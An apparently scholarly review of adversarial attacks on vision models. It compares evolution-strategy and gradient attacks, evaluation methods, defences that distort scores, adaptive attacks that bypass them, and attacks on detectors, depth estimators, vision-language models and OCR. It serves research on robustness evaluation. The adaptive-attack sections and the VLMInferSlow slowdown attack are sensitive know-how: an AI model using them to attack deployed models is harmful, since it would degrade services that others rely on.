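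The search width makes the problem worse. If σ is 1 and the limit is 0.05, clipping turns nearly every candidate into a pattern of full-strength changes. Raising the centre of the search from 0 to 0.05 for one tile increases the chance of a positive change there only from 50% to 52%, so moving the centre barely affects which candidates are tried. This fits the combination of a very low median and a high failure rate. Strong random patterns fool the classifier on many images immediately, but the search improves too little to fool it on the rest. The NES of Roith and colleagues starts from the clean image and makes small changes, so it is slow on easy images but reliable on hard ones.

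CMA-ES seems less sensitive to such choices, perhaps because it adjusts the width of its own sampling distribution. On ResNet-50, Qiu and colleagues report a failure rate of 0.1% and a mean of 281 queries per successful attack. Meunier and colleagues, who used different code and enforced the budget differently, report 0.0% and 270 queries.

None of these papers changes one NES setting at a time, so how much each setting contributes to the gap is unknown. The clipping and the cross-entropy loss could also harm NES more than CMA-ES, which uses only the order of the scores. A useful experiment would start from one paper's configuration and change the population, width, starting point and loss one by one until they matched the other paper's.

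Wang's results don't settle the question. He used the settings suggested in the original papers, but the paper he cites for NES introduces the general optimiser, not the image attack. He also doesn't mention tiles for NES, so his failure rate may resemble that of Qiu and colleagues for a different reason. For the attack that carries its gradient estimate forward, he reports failure rates of 8.4% on Inception v3 and 4.6% on VGG-16. Roith and colleagues quote published rates with these two numbers swapped, so a copying error is possible.

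### An attack that depends less on its settings

Square Attack was less fragile in Wang's tests. His version failed on 0.5% of Inception v3 images and used a mean of 217 queries, compared with 0.3% and 197 in the original paper.

Wang then changed the number of random squares added in each round. The table gives failure rates and mean queries.

| Squares per round | Inception v3 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
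| 1 | 0.4%; 218 | 0.0%; 78 |
| 4 | 0.5%; 253 | 0.0%; 102 |
| 16 | 0.9%; 431 | 0.1%; 194 |

Using sixteen squares about doubled the number of queries or more, but hardly affected the failure rate. Changing the schedule on which the squares shrink had a smaller effect, with mean queries on Inception v3 between 218 and 272. Wang calls one alternative schedule slightly more efficient than the original. It used about four fewer queries on ResNet-50 and one fewer on VGG-16, but 18 more on Inception v3. Without repeated runs, such small differences can't establish a ranking.

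Square Attack has no gradient to estimate, so it needs neither σ nor a step size for following an estimate.

### White-box settings

PGD's main settings are the step size, the number of iterations and the number of random starts. It needs no search width or population either.

Reducing the step size adds far fewer steps for PGD than for NES. If the gradient keeps its sign at a pixel, PGD reaches a perturbation limit of 0.05 in five steps of 0.01 or 50 steps of 0.001. If NES moves the pixel in a nearly random walk, it needs about 25 steps of 0.01 or 2,500 steps of 0.001.

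Tuning these choices gains little on undefended ImageNet classifiers, because ordinary iterative attacks already succeed on nearly every image. It matters more on defended models, but in the tests by Mądry and colleagues and by Croce and Hein, more steps, random restarts, automatic step sizes and the margin loss each lowered accuracy by less than five percentage points.

These effects are smaller than the ten-point gap between the two NES results on ResNet-50, even though that network has no defence. The comparison is rough because the models and budgets differ, and it excludes models that mask their gradients. On those models, changing the loss or using an unusually large step can make a failing white-box attack effective.

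Black-box attacks can use restarts too. When Roith and colleagues attacked a defended MNIST network with CBO, they split a million queries per image across five runs, with limits from 10,000 to 400,000, because they had noticed that longer runs often succeeded. Suya and colleagues observe that the white-box literature's recommendation to run attacks until they converge also applies to black-box attacks. A limit of 10,000 queries often stops an attack before it converges. That limit is reasonable for measuring what an attacker can do with few queries, but a failure within it doesn't show that the image is safe from the attack.

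### Averages that reward failure

Query counts are a second source of confusion. Qiu and colleagues obtained these results for untargeted attacks on ResNet-50 at ε = 0.05.

| Strategy | Success rate | Mean queries, successes only | Mean queries, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1+1)-ES | 70.7% | 88.5 | 2,994 |
| NES | 89.8% | 533 | 1,496 |
| CMA-ES | 99.9% | 281 | 294 |

The (1+1)-ES is three times as fast as CMA-ES when the average covers only its successful runs, but it uses ten times as many queries when the average covers all runs. The first average leaves out the 29% of images on which the (1+1)-ES failed.

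This selection could account for the entire apparent advantage of the (1+1)-ES. Suppose CMA-ES broke every image that the (1+1)-ES broke, with the same average of 88.5 queries, and also broke additional images that took about 750 queries each. Its overall mean would then be 281 queries, about three times that of the (1+1)-ES, even though it was equally fast on the images that both attacks broke.

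The two averages are linked by a simple formula. With success rate s, mean A over the successes and query limit Q, the mean over all runs is

sA + (1 − s)Q.

The second term depends on the query limit, Q. If Q were 100,000 and the additional queries produced no new successes, the average for the (1+1)-ES would rise from 2,994 to about 29,400. An average over all runs is therefore meaningful only alongside its query limit.

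When most attacks fail, the average query count over all runs is a poor measure of speed. In the one-pixel attacks on VGG-16 by Roith and colleagues, the (1+1)-ES averaged 30 queries over its successful runs and differential evolution averaged 1,555. Over all runs, the averages were 9,502 and 9,063, both close to the limit of 10,000 because about nine in ten attacks failed.

Medians can also hide failures on the hardest images. The (1+1)-ES and CMA-ES have nearly the same median here, even with failures included, but a median doesn't change when the hardest 29% of images go from success to failure. Qiu and colleagues reasonably suggest that the (1+1)-ES may suit an attacker who has few computing resources or doesn't need a high success rate, but the hard images matter most for measuring robustness.

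Plotting the share of images broken within each number of queries avoids these problems. Unlike a single average, the plot would show that the NES configuration from Qiu and colleagues is ahead after 19 queries, while the one from Roith and colleagues is ahead at 10,000.

### Making a comparison fair

A fair comparison requires the same model, correctly classified images, input resolution, norm, ε and goal (targeted or untargeted). *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) provides a framework for this. It implements 29 query attacks and 30 transfer attacks in common pipelines, so that the methods share as much code as possible, and tests them under ℓ2 and ℓ∞ budgets with targeted and untargeted goals.

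To check whether the choice of images matters, they also drew five random sets of 1,000 ImageNet images, one per class, and concluded that such a set is diverse enough to reflect an attack's performance reliably. Individual images vary much more. Zheng and colleagues found that images far from the decision boundary take more queries under many attacks, so a sample with too many easy images would make all of them look more effective. If the list of images is published, two attacks can be compared on the same images, so easy images don't favour either one.

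A fair comparison gives both attacks the same information. Suya and colleagues found papers that gave a new attack more knowledge than the older ones it beat. When they gave a weaker baseline access to substitute models, the result overturned one paper's claim of superiority. In BlackboxBench, the best score-based attacks, MCG and PRGF, both use substitute models. Among methods that don't, Square Attack leads the random searches and SignHunter leads the gradient estimators. An evolution strategy that uses only queries should be compared with these methods without substitute models.

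Running methods in the same code does not guarantee that they are equally well tuned. Each method should receive the same tuning effort, on images kept out of the test. Tuning can take more queries than the test. Trying four widths, three population sizes and three step sizes on 100 images takes up to 36 million queries at a limit of 10,000 per image, while a test on 1,000 images with a mean of 1,044 queries takes about one million. The report should state any queries used to tune on the target model, because a real black-box attacker would have to make them too. Tuning on a substitute model avoids these queries but relies on outside knowledge, which the report should also state.

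The results should include the success rate at the query limit, the curve of success rate against queries up to that limit, and the number of failures. The query count should include every call to the model, even those that only check for success. Running time should have its own column. Suya and colleagues point out that researchers often compare transfer attacks after equal numbers of iterations, although an iteration takes much longer in some attacks than in others. When they gave each attack equal time instead, some ran more iterations and reached higher success rates. The DACES experiments showed that query attacks also differ in running time.

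Finally, random methods need repeated runs with different seeds. If each independent run has a 50% chance of breaking an image, averaging over five runs gives an expected success rate of 50%, while counting the image as broken if any run succeeds gives 97%. The second count is legitimate if the attack is reported as using five restarts and the query count includes all five runs.

Repeated seeds would also show why the (1+1)-ES fails on some images. If it failed on the same 29% of ResNet-50 images in every run, it would be unable to break them at this budget. If it failed on different images each time, the cause would be unlucky starting points, and restarting after a few hundred queries might remove most of its disadvantage. Qiu and colleagues report no repeated runs that would distinguish between these explanations.

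## When does one kind of attack succeed where the other fails?

Anyone who holds a model's weights can also submit images and read the scores, so a white-box attacker can run any black-box attack. When an evolution strategy fools the model on an image where PGD failed, PGD was too weak for that model, but gradients may still be useful for attacking it. It is less surprising when PGD succeeds and an evolution strategy fails, because a black-box attacker has less information and a limited number of queries. A defence can make either kind of attack fail even though images that fool the model still exist.

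### How a model can hide its gradient

Saturation is one of several causes of gradient masking. In the very confident CIFAR-10 model, for example, gradient entries rounded to zero. The model's scores for nearby images are saturated too, so a black-box search has to reach a candidate far enough away to lower the model's confidence.

Another cause is an operation that is flat almost everywhere, such as rounding. Sampling can recover the slope if the search width σ is large enough. Suppose a model rounds each pixel value to the nearest multiple of 0.1, and a pixel lies in the middle of a step. With σ = 0.05, the slope of the average over the samples is about 99% of the slope without rounding. With σ = 0.01, it is only 0.003%, because the nearest jump is five standard deviations away.

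A loss can also be jagged. The function x + 0.01 sin(1000x) rises by at least 0.08 whenever x increases by 0.1, but its slope swings between −9 and 11 and has the wrong sign at 47% of points. Evolution-strategy sampling with σ = 0.01 removes the ripple almost completely and leaves the overall slope of 1. A white-box attacker can do the same by averaging gradients over noisy copies of the image. Averaging doesn't work for rounding, because the gradients are all zero, but the attacker can replace the rounding with a smooth function during the backward pass.

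A model that adds fresh noise to every input hides its gradient differently. Each gradient belongs to a slightly different function, so the attacker has to average several of them. The noise also affects the scores, so an attacker can't avoid it by using queries instead. Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026) tested this in *Random Logit Scaling* on an ImageNet ResNet-50 with Gaussian input noise of width 0.01. The success rate of NES fell only from 99.3% to 97.0%, probably because it averages 60 samples at each step. The success rate of Bandit, which carries its gradient estimate forward between steps, fell from 99.6% to 53.2%.

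Researchers learned to look for gradient masking after many proposed defences had failed. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban, 2020) recounts that Athalye and colleagues described the problem in 2018 as "obfuscated gradients", and that gradient-free attacks, including some from Uesato's and Ilyas's teams that year, easily broke defences with this problem. *Adversarial Vision Challenge*, an account of a contest between attacks and defended models, also attributes most failed attacks to trivial side effects such as gradient masking.

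### A masked model whose true robustness is known

Shaeiri and colleagues trained an MNIST classifier to withstand ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.5, which should be impossible because changes that large let an attacker turn every pixel of every image mid-grey. The classifier then gives every image the same label, so its robust accuracy can't exceed the share of the most common digit, about 11% of the test set. The gradient attacks gave very different figures for robust accuracy.

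| Attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| PGD with the settings used in training | 80% |
| PGD, 1,000 steps of 0.01 | 30% |
| Full gradient instead of its sign, 2,000 steps | 14–20% |

The last attack multiplied the gradient by 50,000 at each step, which suggests that most of the gradient's entries were tiny. The attack still didn't reach 11%, though turning the image grey requires no gradient or queries.

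Shaeiri and colleagues conclude that the model had overfitted to a weak attack during training. When they trained it with more, smaller PGD steps, its accuracy under that stronger attack was only 30%. The stronger attacks hardly affected the accuracy of a model trained for changes of up to 0.4.

Their MNIST models had also passed checks with black-box, gradient-free and brute-force attacks. If those checks included the model trained for 0.5, they missed a flaw that better-tuned gradient attacks exposed.

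### Why evaluation suites include a gradient-free attack

A gradient-free attack is still a useful check because it doesn't fail for the same reasons as PGD. AutoAttack includes Square Attack for this purpose and counts an image as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack in the suite. If Square Attack causes errors on many images that the gradient attacks did not, the evaluator should suspect gradient masking and look for a better white-box attack.

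The opposite result, in which Square Attack fails, is weaker evidence. The attack may fail because the image is hard to attack without a gradient in a limited number of queries. It also relies on the model's scores, and a defence can distort those as well as gradients.

RobustBench restricts defences that use randomness or run an optimisation loop on each input. Its maintainers explain that such defences often make gradient attacks harder without adding much robustness, except where they come with a mathematical guarantee. They also welcome results from adaptive attacks, which evaluators design using knowledge of the specific defence, especially when AutoAttack displays a warning that it may have overestimated robustness.

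### The MNIST challenge

Roith and colleagues report a case in which black-box attacks beat PGD. The target was an adversarially trained classifier from *MNIST challenge* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), a public contest with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. The table combines the contest's leaderboard results with the CBO result.

| Attack | Access | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, one start | white-box | 92.52% |
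| PGD, 50 starts | white-box | 89.62% |
| CBO, one million queries | black-box | 88.53% |
| Square Attack, one million queries | black-box | 88.25% |
| PGD with more varied starts | white-box | 88.13% |
| Guided Local Attack | white-box | 88.00% |

Roith and colleagues conclude that CBO can beat gradient-based methods in this case. It fooled about 109 more of the 10,000 test images than the standard PGD attack did. However, PGD's 50 runs of 100 steps take 5,000 gradients, or 10,000 passes through the network, while CBO could use 100 times as many. Increasing PGD's starts from one to 50 reduced accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, so more starts might have closed some of the gap.

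Some gradient attacks on the leaderboard also do better than CBO. One is a version of PGD that chooses starting points that produce diverse outputs from the network. It also finished ahead of Square Attack, but the leaderboard doesn't list its number of steps or restarts, so the choice of starting points may not account for the whole improvement. The margin loss didn't help PGD, which reached 89.71% with that loss and 50 starts. Standard PGD therefore seems to be weak more because of its search than because of its loss.

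The classifier's training may explain why the starting point matters so much. MNIST pixels are mostly black or white, so a change of at most 0.3 leaves a black pixel at 0.3 or below and a white one at 0.7 or above. A network can undo these changes by treating everything below 0.5 as black and everything above it as white. If the classifier learned something similar, its loss would be nearly flat in many directions, and an attack would depend on starting near one of the few points where the loss has a useful slope. No experiment in the challenge tests this explanation.

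MNIST's small images also favour black-box attacks. Each has 784 pixel values, so a million queries would be enough for more than 1,200 complete gradient estimates by finite differences. The same number of queries would be enough for only six on a 224×224 colour image. CBO's success on MNIST is therefore poor evidence of how well it would do against PGD on a robust ImageNet model.

Roith and colleagues also compare CBO with the 2017 black-box contest's winning attack, which left the model with 92.76% accuracy. That comparison is weak evidence about the search methods because the contest was for transfer attacks. Madry and colleagues kept the weights secret, and entrants submitted one finished set of perturbed images, whereas CBO could query the model up to a million times per image.

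The strongest white-box and black-box attacks give results within about half a percentage point of each other. The model's true robust accuracy can't be higher than 88.00%, and the agreement between such different methods suggests it may not be much lower.

### Random Logit Scaling

Some defences disturb the scores that a black-box attacker reads instead of the gradient. Random Logit Scaling, from Dashtbani and colleagues, multiplies all of a model's logits by a new random number m for each query. Because m is positive, the order of the classes doesn't change, so the model's label and its clean accuracy stay the same. The ratio between two class probabilities becomes

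p′ᵢ/p′ⱼ = (pᵢ/pⱼ)ᵐ.

For example, suppose a two-class model gives the true class a probability of 60%. With m = 0.5, the attacker sees 55%. The attacker then finds a better perturbation that lowers the true probability to 55%, but the defence draws m = 10 for this query and returns 88%, so the search rejects the improvement. This affects even CMA-ES, which uses only the order of the scores, because m changes from one candidate to the next.

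Dashtbani and colleagues tested untargeted attacks on an ImageNet ResNet-50 with ε = 0.05 and 10,000 queries. The table gives success rates for two ranges of m. SignHunter estimates only the signs of the gradient.

| Attack | No defence | m from 0.5 to 10 | m from 0.5 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 99.3% | 57.8% | 56.9% |
| Bandit | 99.6% | 54.2% | 27.5% |
| Square Attack | 100% | 59.6% | 48.5% |
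| SignHunter | 100% | 24.5% | 21.4% |

With the wider range, Square Attack's successes took 14 queries on average, compared with 74 on the undefended model. Most of them probably came from its starting pattern or a few random squares, before the search depended on reliable scores, so distorting the scores couldn't stop them.

The defence does not reduce accuracy on clean inputs, but it makes the confidence scores less trustworthy for everyone. On CIFAR-10, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy rose from 2.7 percentage points to 4.0 with the narrower range and 4.5 with the wider one. Dashtbani and colleagues warn that this matters in applications such as medicine, where a user may act only on confident predictions.

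### Gradient confusion

*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* describes a defence that distorts the scores deliberately instead of at random. For each query, it

1. computes how every logit changes with the pixel values
2. uses this to find changes to the probabilities that would point an attacker away from the true gradient
3. solves a constrained optimisation problem for a new set of probabilities, with a nominal limit of 0.5 on the sum of the absolute changes
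4. restores the original top label if the optimisation has changed it.

On ImageNet, it optimises only 20 of the 1,000 probabilities to save time.

The paper compares this defence with Random Logit Scaling, using the narrower range of m, on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18. Each attack had 1,000 queries. The first three used an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, while the sparse attack BruSLe limits the number of changed pixels.

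| Attack | No defence | Random Logit Scaling | Gradient confusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 99.4% | 47.3% | 30.7% |
| SignHunter | 99.0% | 21.1% | 14.5% |
| Bandit | 98.0% | 25.1% | 28.1% |
| BruSLe | 79.8% | 51.8% | 38.6% |

The gradient confusion defence compared less favourably with other defences on a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. Square Attack succeeded on 33.8% of images under gradient confusion and 26.7% under AAA, an older defence that reshapes the loss.

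The defence again does not reduce clean accuracy, but it adds about 15% to the running time and distorts the scores more than competing defences. On ImageNet, the absolute changes to the probabilities added up to 0.58 on average, equivalent to moving about 29 percentage points of probability between classes. The total for Random Logit Scaling was 0.33. The defence's average exceeds the nominal limit of 0.5, presumably because it rescales the probabilities and sometimes restores the label after the optimisation.

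The measured change in direction doesn't fully explain why the defence works. Over 100 steps of Square Attack on CIFAR-10, the direction implied by the altered scores differed from the direction without the defence by about 25° to 28° on average. In the linear model, a gradient attack following a direction 27° off would still make 89% of the normal progress, and a random search comparing two nearby images would choose wrongly about 15% of the time. NES often succeeds with estimates more than 89° from the gradient, although its errors are random and partly cancel over successive steps. The altered scores may also jump between neighbouring images, which would disrupt a search in ways that the average angle doesn't measure.

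### Can an adaptive attacker still succeed?

Adapting an attack to a defence can make it succeed much more often. The AAA defence makes the loss rise and fall like a sine wave, so an ordinary search gets stuck in a false minimum. Dashtbani and colleagues modified Square Attack to reverse direction whenever it stopped making progress. On CIFAR-10, its success rate against AAA rose from 45.8% to 81.4%, though successful attacks took an average of 2,946 queries instead of 115.

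An attacker can weaken Random Logit Scaling by querying each candidate several times and averaging the answers. In tests on CIFAR-10 with ten queries per candidate, Square Attack's success rate rose from 40.5% to 55.5% for the narrower range of the random scaling factor m, and from 36.3% to 42.5% for the wider one. Averaging works slowly because the noise is large. For m between 0.5 and 10, the standard deviation is 52% of the mean, and reducing this to 1% would take about 2,700 queries per candidate.

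An attacker may not need to average, however. Dashtbani and colleagues assume that the model returns the scaled logits, and the random factor cancels in any ratio of logit differences. The DLR loss from AutoAttack is such a ratio, so its value is the same with and without the defence. A search that used this loss should therefore need only one query per candidate. If the model returned rounded probabilities instead, large values of m would push many of them to 0 or 1 and destroy this information. A convincing evaluation of the defence should include a test with a scale-free loss.

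The adaptive tests of gradient confusion are also weak. On the vision transformer, Square Attack succeeded 24.0% of the time when it averaged ten answers and 30.1% when it reversed direction. Ordinary Square Attack reached 33.8% on the same model under an ℓ∞ budget. The paper doesn't state the norm for the adaptive tests, but if it was also ℓ∞, the adaptive attacks were weaker than the attack they were supposed to improve. Averaging is a particularly poor choice because the defence returns the same answer each time. The two defences also share an author, Sadeghzadeh, so these adaptive results come from the developers rather than an independent team.

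Neither defence changes the label the model assigns to any image. Every perturbation that fooled the original model therefore still fools the defended one, and the smallest successful perturbation is the same size. If robust accuracy is measured against the best possible attack, both defences leave it unchanged.

A white-box attacker can ignore the altered scores and run PGD on the underlying classifier. With Random Logit Scaling, the attacker doesn't even need to bypass the defense. Scaling the logits multiplies the gradient of the margin loss by the scaling factor m, which doesn't change the gradient's sign, so PGD takes the same steps as it would without the defense.

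A transfer attack doesn't need the target's scores either, and a label-only attack gets the same answers as before. Dashtbani and colleagues acknowledge this limit, but point out that label-only attacks usually need thousands of queries, while the best score-based attacks need dozens. The defences can therefore make a black-box attack more expensive, which helps if the attacker has no good substitute model and pays for each query.

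### Limiting and monitoring queries

A service can also limit how many queries each user makes instead of changing its scores. In the results for gradient confusion, a limit of 1,000 queries per image did little to protect undefended classifiers under an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05. Square Attack still succeeded on 99.4% of images for the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 and 99.5% for the ImageNet ResNet-50.

A query limit matters more when the attack is harder. Under an ℓ2 budget of 1 on CIFAR-10, Square Attack succeeded on 87.8% of images with 1,000 queries. Dashtbani and colleagues measured 97.8% with 10,000 queries on the same architecture, though they trained the network themselves. Targeted NES attacks on ImageNet needed a median of 11,550 queries with full scores, so a limit of 1,000 would stop most attempts.

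A service can monitor its queries for signs of an attack. Most services don't usually receive a population of slightly different copies of one image, and the extra queries needed to overcome a defence make this pattern easier to notice. Dashtbani and colleagues mention this as an added benefit of forcing the attacker to make more queries, but they don't measure detection. An evaluation would have to report how many attacks the monitor catches, after how many queries, and how often it blocks ordinary users. False alarms could be common in services that process video, because successive frames are nearly identical.

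Query limits and monitoring have no effect on white-box attacks, because the attacker computes the perturbation on a private copy of the model and submits only the finished image. They also don't work when the model runs on the attacker's own hardware, where the operator can't control the number of queries.

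## Do the findings hold for detectors, depth estimators and vision-language models?

An object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence score. A depth estimator returns a distance for every pixel, and a vision-language model returns text about an image. Attacks on these models therefore replace the classification loss with a different objective. PGD needs an objective with a useful gradient, but an evolution strategy needs only the objective's value, so it can directly optimize quantities that change in jumps, such as the length of a caption.

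These outputs have no single label to flip, so each experiment has to define its own measure of success.

| Output | What the attack tries to change | How the experiment measures the result |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes | confidence in the top object class | success if it falls by at least 0.25, to 0.10 or less |
| Depth map | distance from a chosen false depth map | how much of the object remains in the depth map |
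| Caption | its length | percentage increase in length |
| Transcribed page | similarity to the normal transcription | success if similarity falls to 5% or less |

The depth and caption experiments report severity directly, while the other two apply a threshold to it.

There is less evidence on black-box attacks for these models. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists 29 representative attacks on visual perception, of which 20 are white-box and nine are black-box. Most of the 29 target detectors, trackers and other models with structured outputs.

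### Evolving a patch against object detectors

*Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues, 2026) uses NES to evolve a square patch. In each round, the attack picks a position on a grid, favouring positions with features that worked before, such as overlap with an object. It then changes the patch's pixels to lower the detector's confidence in the top class. If progress stalls, the attack enlarges the patch to the next size.

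They compared this growing patch with one fixed at 160×160 pixels. Each cell gives the success rate, the median share of the image covered by the patch, and the reported median number of queries.

| Detector | Growing patch | Fixed patch |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 (convolutional) | 77.5%; 8.3%; 1,079 | 71.1%; 14.8%; 133 |
| Faster R-CNN (convolutional) | 89.7%; 0.9%; 177 | 79.6%; 14.8%; 111 |
| YOLOS (transformer) | 59.1%; 8.3%; 290 | 55.4%; 14.8%; 35 |

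Some of these figures are doubtful. The paper's text gives a median of 49 calls on YOLOv5, but 49 is probably the number of rounds, since 49 rounds of 22 queries plus one more query make exactly 1,079. The YOLOS counts don't fit this formula, but they may be rounds too. A faster-growing version is reported to have needed a median of 47.5 queries on YOLOS, which is only about two rounds, yet its median patch had reached full size. If the 290 in the table also counts rounds, the attack used about 6,400 queries.

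The paper reports a 90% success rate on Faster R-CNN but a confidence drop of 0.075 for the same attack. These figures are hard to reconcile, because every success requires a drop of at least 0.25. A 90% success rate should produce a much larger figure, unless the confidence-drop column measures something else.

As with classifiers, larger perturbations make attacks more successful, though how much depends on the model. On YOLOv5, 20% to 30% of attacks succeeded with patches up to 40 pixels wide, 45% to 50% with patches up to 80 pixels and 65% to 70% with patches up to 160. On YOLOS, the success rate levelled off near 60%.

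Starting with the largest patch, rather than growing a small one, used fewer queries but succeeded less often on all three detectors. A perfect search would never do worse with a larger patch, because it could copy the original image into the extra pixels. But the actual search has to find 76,800 values for a 160-pixel patch, compared with 4,800 for a 40-pixel one. When a small patch grows, the attack enlarges the existing pattern, so the larger search starts with a coarse solution that already partly works.

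Choosing the position carefully made little difference to the success rate. Without the cues about objects and texture, the attack succeeded on 78.9% of images against YOLOv5 and 89.6% against Faster R-CNN, though the median number of queries for Faster R-CNN doubled to 353. Position seems to matter more for other kinds of perturbation. *Out-of-the-box* (2025) reports that black-box attacks on detectors work better for the same amount of visible distortion when they change only the pixels responsible for a detection. Square Attack and two other methods also improved when guided towards those pixels.

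A detector makes such regions easier to find than a classifier does, because its boxes show where the objects are. *Generating Minimalist Adversarial Perturbations to Test Object-Detection Models* (2024) describes an earlier evolutionary attack, EvoAttack, that adds noise only where the detector has found an object. Searching the whole image is harder. *A Large-scale Multiple-objective Method for Black-box Attack against Object Detection* (2022) notes that a detector's input can have millions of values, too many for an ordinary genetic algorithm to converge within a limited number of queries. Its method therefore uses gradient information to create the initial population and divides the search into smaller parts.

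The patch experiments don't measure how much the gradient would help. MohajerAnsari and colleagues quote a result for DPatch, a white-box attack whose 40×40 patch reduced mean average precision, a summary of accuracy over all objects, from 65.7% to zero. This isn't a direct comparison, because DPatch uses the same patch on every image and tries to disrupt every detection, while their attack designs a new patch for each image and suppresses one class. Some of their attack's successes may also come from covering the object, which a plain grey patch would do too.

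### Projecting light to change a depth map

Kusakabe, Hirose and colleagues (2025), in *Projection-based Adversarial Attack using Physics-in-the-Loop Optimization for Monocular Depth Estimation*, attacked models that estimate depth from a single camera. They projected patterns of light onto objects in a scale model of a room and used separable CMA-ES, the diagonal version, to

minimise f(δ) = Σ |d(δ) − d_target|, summed over a region on the object's surface.

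Here δ is the pattern of light, d(δ) is the estimated depth at each pixel, and d_target is the depth map of the room without the object. A perfect attack would remove the object from the estimated depth map.

The system scores each candidate pattern by projecting it, photographing the scene and running the depth estimator on the photograph. The search has three variables for each pixel in the region, one per colour. Kusakabe and colleagues set the population to 4 + ⌊3 ln n⌋ for n variables, so their populations of 28 to 32 correspond to about 3,000 to 16,000 variables. The runs lasted 800 to 1,700 generations, or 24,000 to 54,400 candidates. At one second per candidate, the shortest run would take almost seven hours.

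They measure severity with a presence rate:

e = average of |d(δ) − d_background| / |d_original − d_background|.

A value of 1 means the object is fully present, and 0 means it has disappeared. Against the small version of Depth Anything V2, a recent depth model, the attack reached 0.312. For an object one metre in front of a wall, this would be an average error of about 69 centimetres, assuming the estimates lay between the object and the wall.

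Earlier work by a related team used MOEA/D, an evolutionary algorithm that combined a few local patterns. CMA-ES made more of the object disappear than MOEA/D did when both ran for 900 generations with a population of 28. Kusakabe and colleagues think the small set of patterns limited the earlier method. A small search space makes each trial more informative, as tiling does for classifiers, but it can also exclude the strongest perturbations.

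Optimising the pattern in the real scene also made the attack more effective. One pattern designed in simulation made half of a locker vanish there, but had a much weaker effect when projected onto the real object. Optimising in the real scene produced an effect comparable to the simulated one.

The paper has no white-box comparison, and a fair one would require more than the depth estimator's weights. Backpropagation through the estimator can calculate how the depth estimate depends on the photograph, but not how the photograph depends on the projected light. For that, a white-box attacker would need a differentiable model of the projector, the object's surface and the camera, and the simulation result shows how errors in such a model can weaken an attack. An evolution strategy doesn't need this model, because the function it queries can include the projector, surface and camera themselves.

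Kusakabe and colleagues don't report the perturbation's size in any norm, and they acknowledge that it is large and easy to see. Because it is made with projected light, it can only brighten surfaces. The experiment shows that CMA-ES can find a strong, localised perturbation that causes severe depth errors, but not how small the perturbation could be and still cause them.

### Making a vision-language model write more

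A vision-language model generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. A longer answer therefore takes more time and energy. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *VLMInferSlow*, use NES to find image changes that lengthen the answer. Their attack maximises a weighted sum of three terms:

- the number of tokens in the answer
- a term that rises as the model becomes less likely to stop, especially near the end of the answer
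- a term that rises as the 100 most likely tokens at each position become more equally likely.

The attack takes 500 steps, each using ten queries, one for each of five random directions and their opposites. On Flamingo, the mean ℓ2 size of the perturbation was 10.63. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this equals changing every value in a 224×224 image by about seven grey levels.

Wang and colleagues compared the attack with two white-box methods, NICGSlowdown and Verbose Images. The table gives the average increase in caption length for MS-COCO photographs.

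| Model | NICGSlowdown | Verbose Images | VLMInferSlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flamingo | 47.6% | 122.4% | 128.5% |
| BLIP | 53.8% | 125.1% | 72.0% |
| GIT | 44.5% | 100.3% | 75.9% |
| Florence | 43.1% | 20.3% | 52.0% |

The VLMInferSlow paper describes its black-box results as comparable to the white-box ones. But Verbose Images, a white-box attack, did much better than VLMInferSlow on two of the four models, and on three of the four when the photographs came from ImageNet. The white-box attacks ran for only 50 iterations, while VLMInferSlow used about 5,000 queries. On Flamingo, VLMInferSlow's perturbations were three times as large as NICGSlowdown's and 1.5 times as large as those from Verbose Images. These ratios are similar to the gap between NES and white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 classifiers, but the three attacks on Flamingo optimise different objectives, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

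Transferring the white-box images to other models barely worked, changing caption length on MS-COCO by between −9% and +8%.

As with classifiers, this attack was weaker when the attacker saw less of the model's output. The length term requires only the generated text, but the other two terms require token probabilities. With the length term alone, the increase on Flamingo was 63.7%, about half the increase with the full objective.

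The search width of 0.1 is 100 times the width that Ilyas and colleagues used on classifiers. A wide search makes sense here because length changes only in whole tokens, so very small changes to the image often leave the length the same. But at this width, the noise in each trial image has an ℓ2 size of about 39, which is more than three times that of the final perturbation and close to that of the Gaussian noise Wang and colleagues include as an obvious corruption. The trial images sent as queries would therefore look noisy, even though the final image may look normal.

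A percentage increase can also exaggerate an attack's severity when the original answer is short. Flamingo's caption for one photograph grew from 6 tokens to 39, while a description from Florence grew from 68 to 182. The first increase is larger as a percentage, but the second adds more than three times as many tokens and so probably takes more computation.

### Attacking text recognition with only the text

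Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems*, give the attacker even less information. Their target is DeepSeek-OCR, which transcribes a photographed page, and the attacker sees only the transcription. The attack minimises the similarity between the new transcription a and the normal one b,

ρ = 2M/(|a| + |b|),

where M is the total length of the matching passages and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the two texts. Identical texts score 1. The attack estimates a gradient from random directions, much as NES does. Each of its 20 steps uses eight queries for the estimate and one to check the result, so with one query on the original page the total is at most 181. The perturbation can change each pixel value by up to 8/255.

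None of the nine test pages reached the success threshold of ρ ≤ 0.05. Attempts to make the model produce a chosen text also failed. The most dramatic result came from a demonstration page that Sun and colleagues excluded from the count. Its transcription grew from 7,775 characters to 27,411 as the model began repeating itself, and ρ fell to 0.057. This page would still have missed the threshold, so the threshold can count an attack as failed even when it makes the transcription useless.

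The small query budget probably explains part of the result. Over 20 steps, the attack tests only 80 random directions. If the model receives a 1024×1024 colour image, the formula for mirrored pairs gives a cosine of about 0.005 between the estimated and true gradients, even if the true gradient stays fixed. The loss also provides no information when both noisy copies produce the same text. Sun and colleagues warn that this can happen because their system rounds each image to 8 bits and compresses it as a JPEG before transcribing it.

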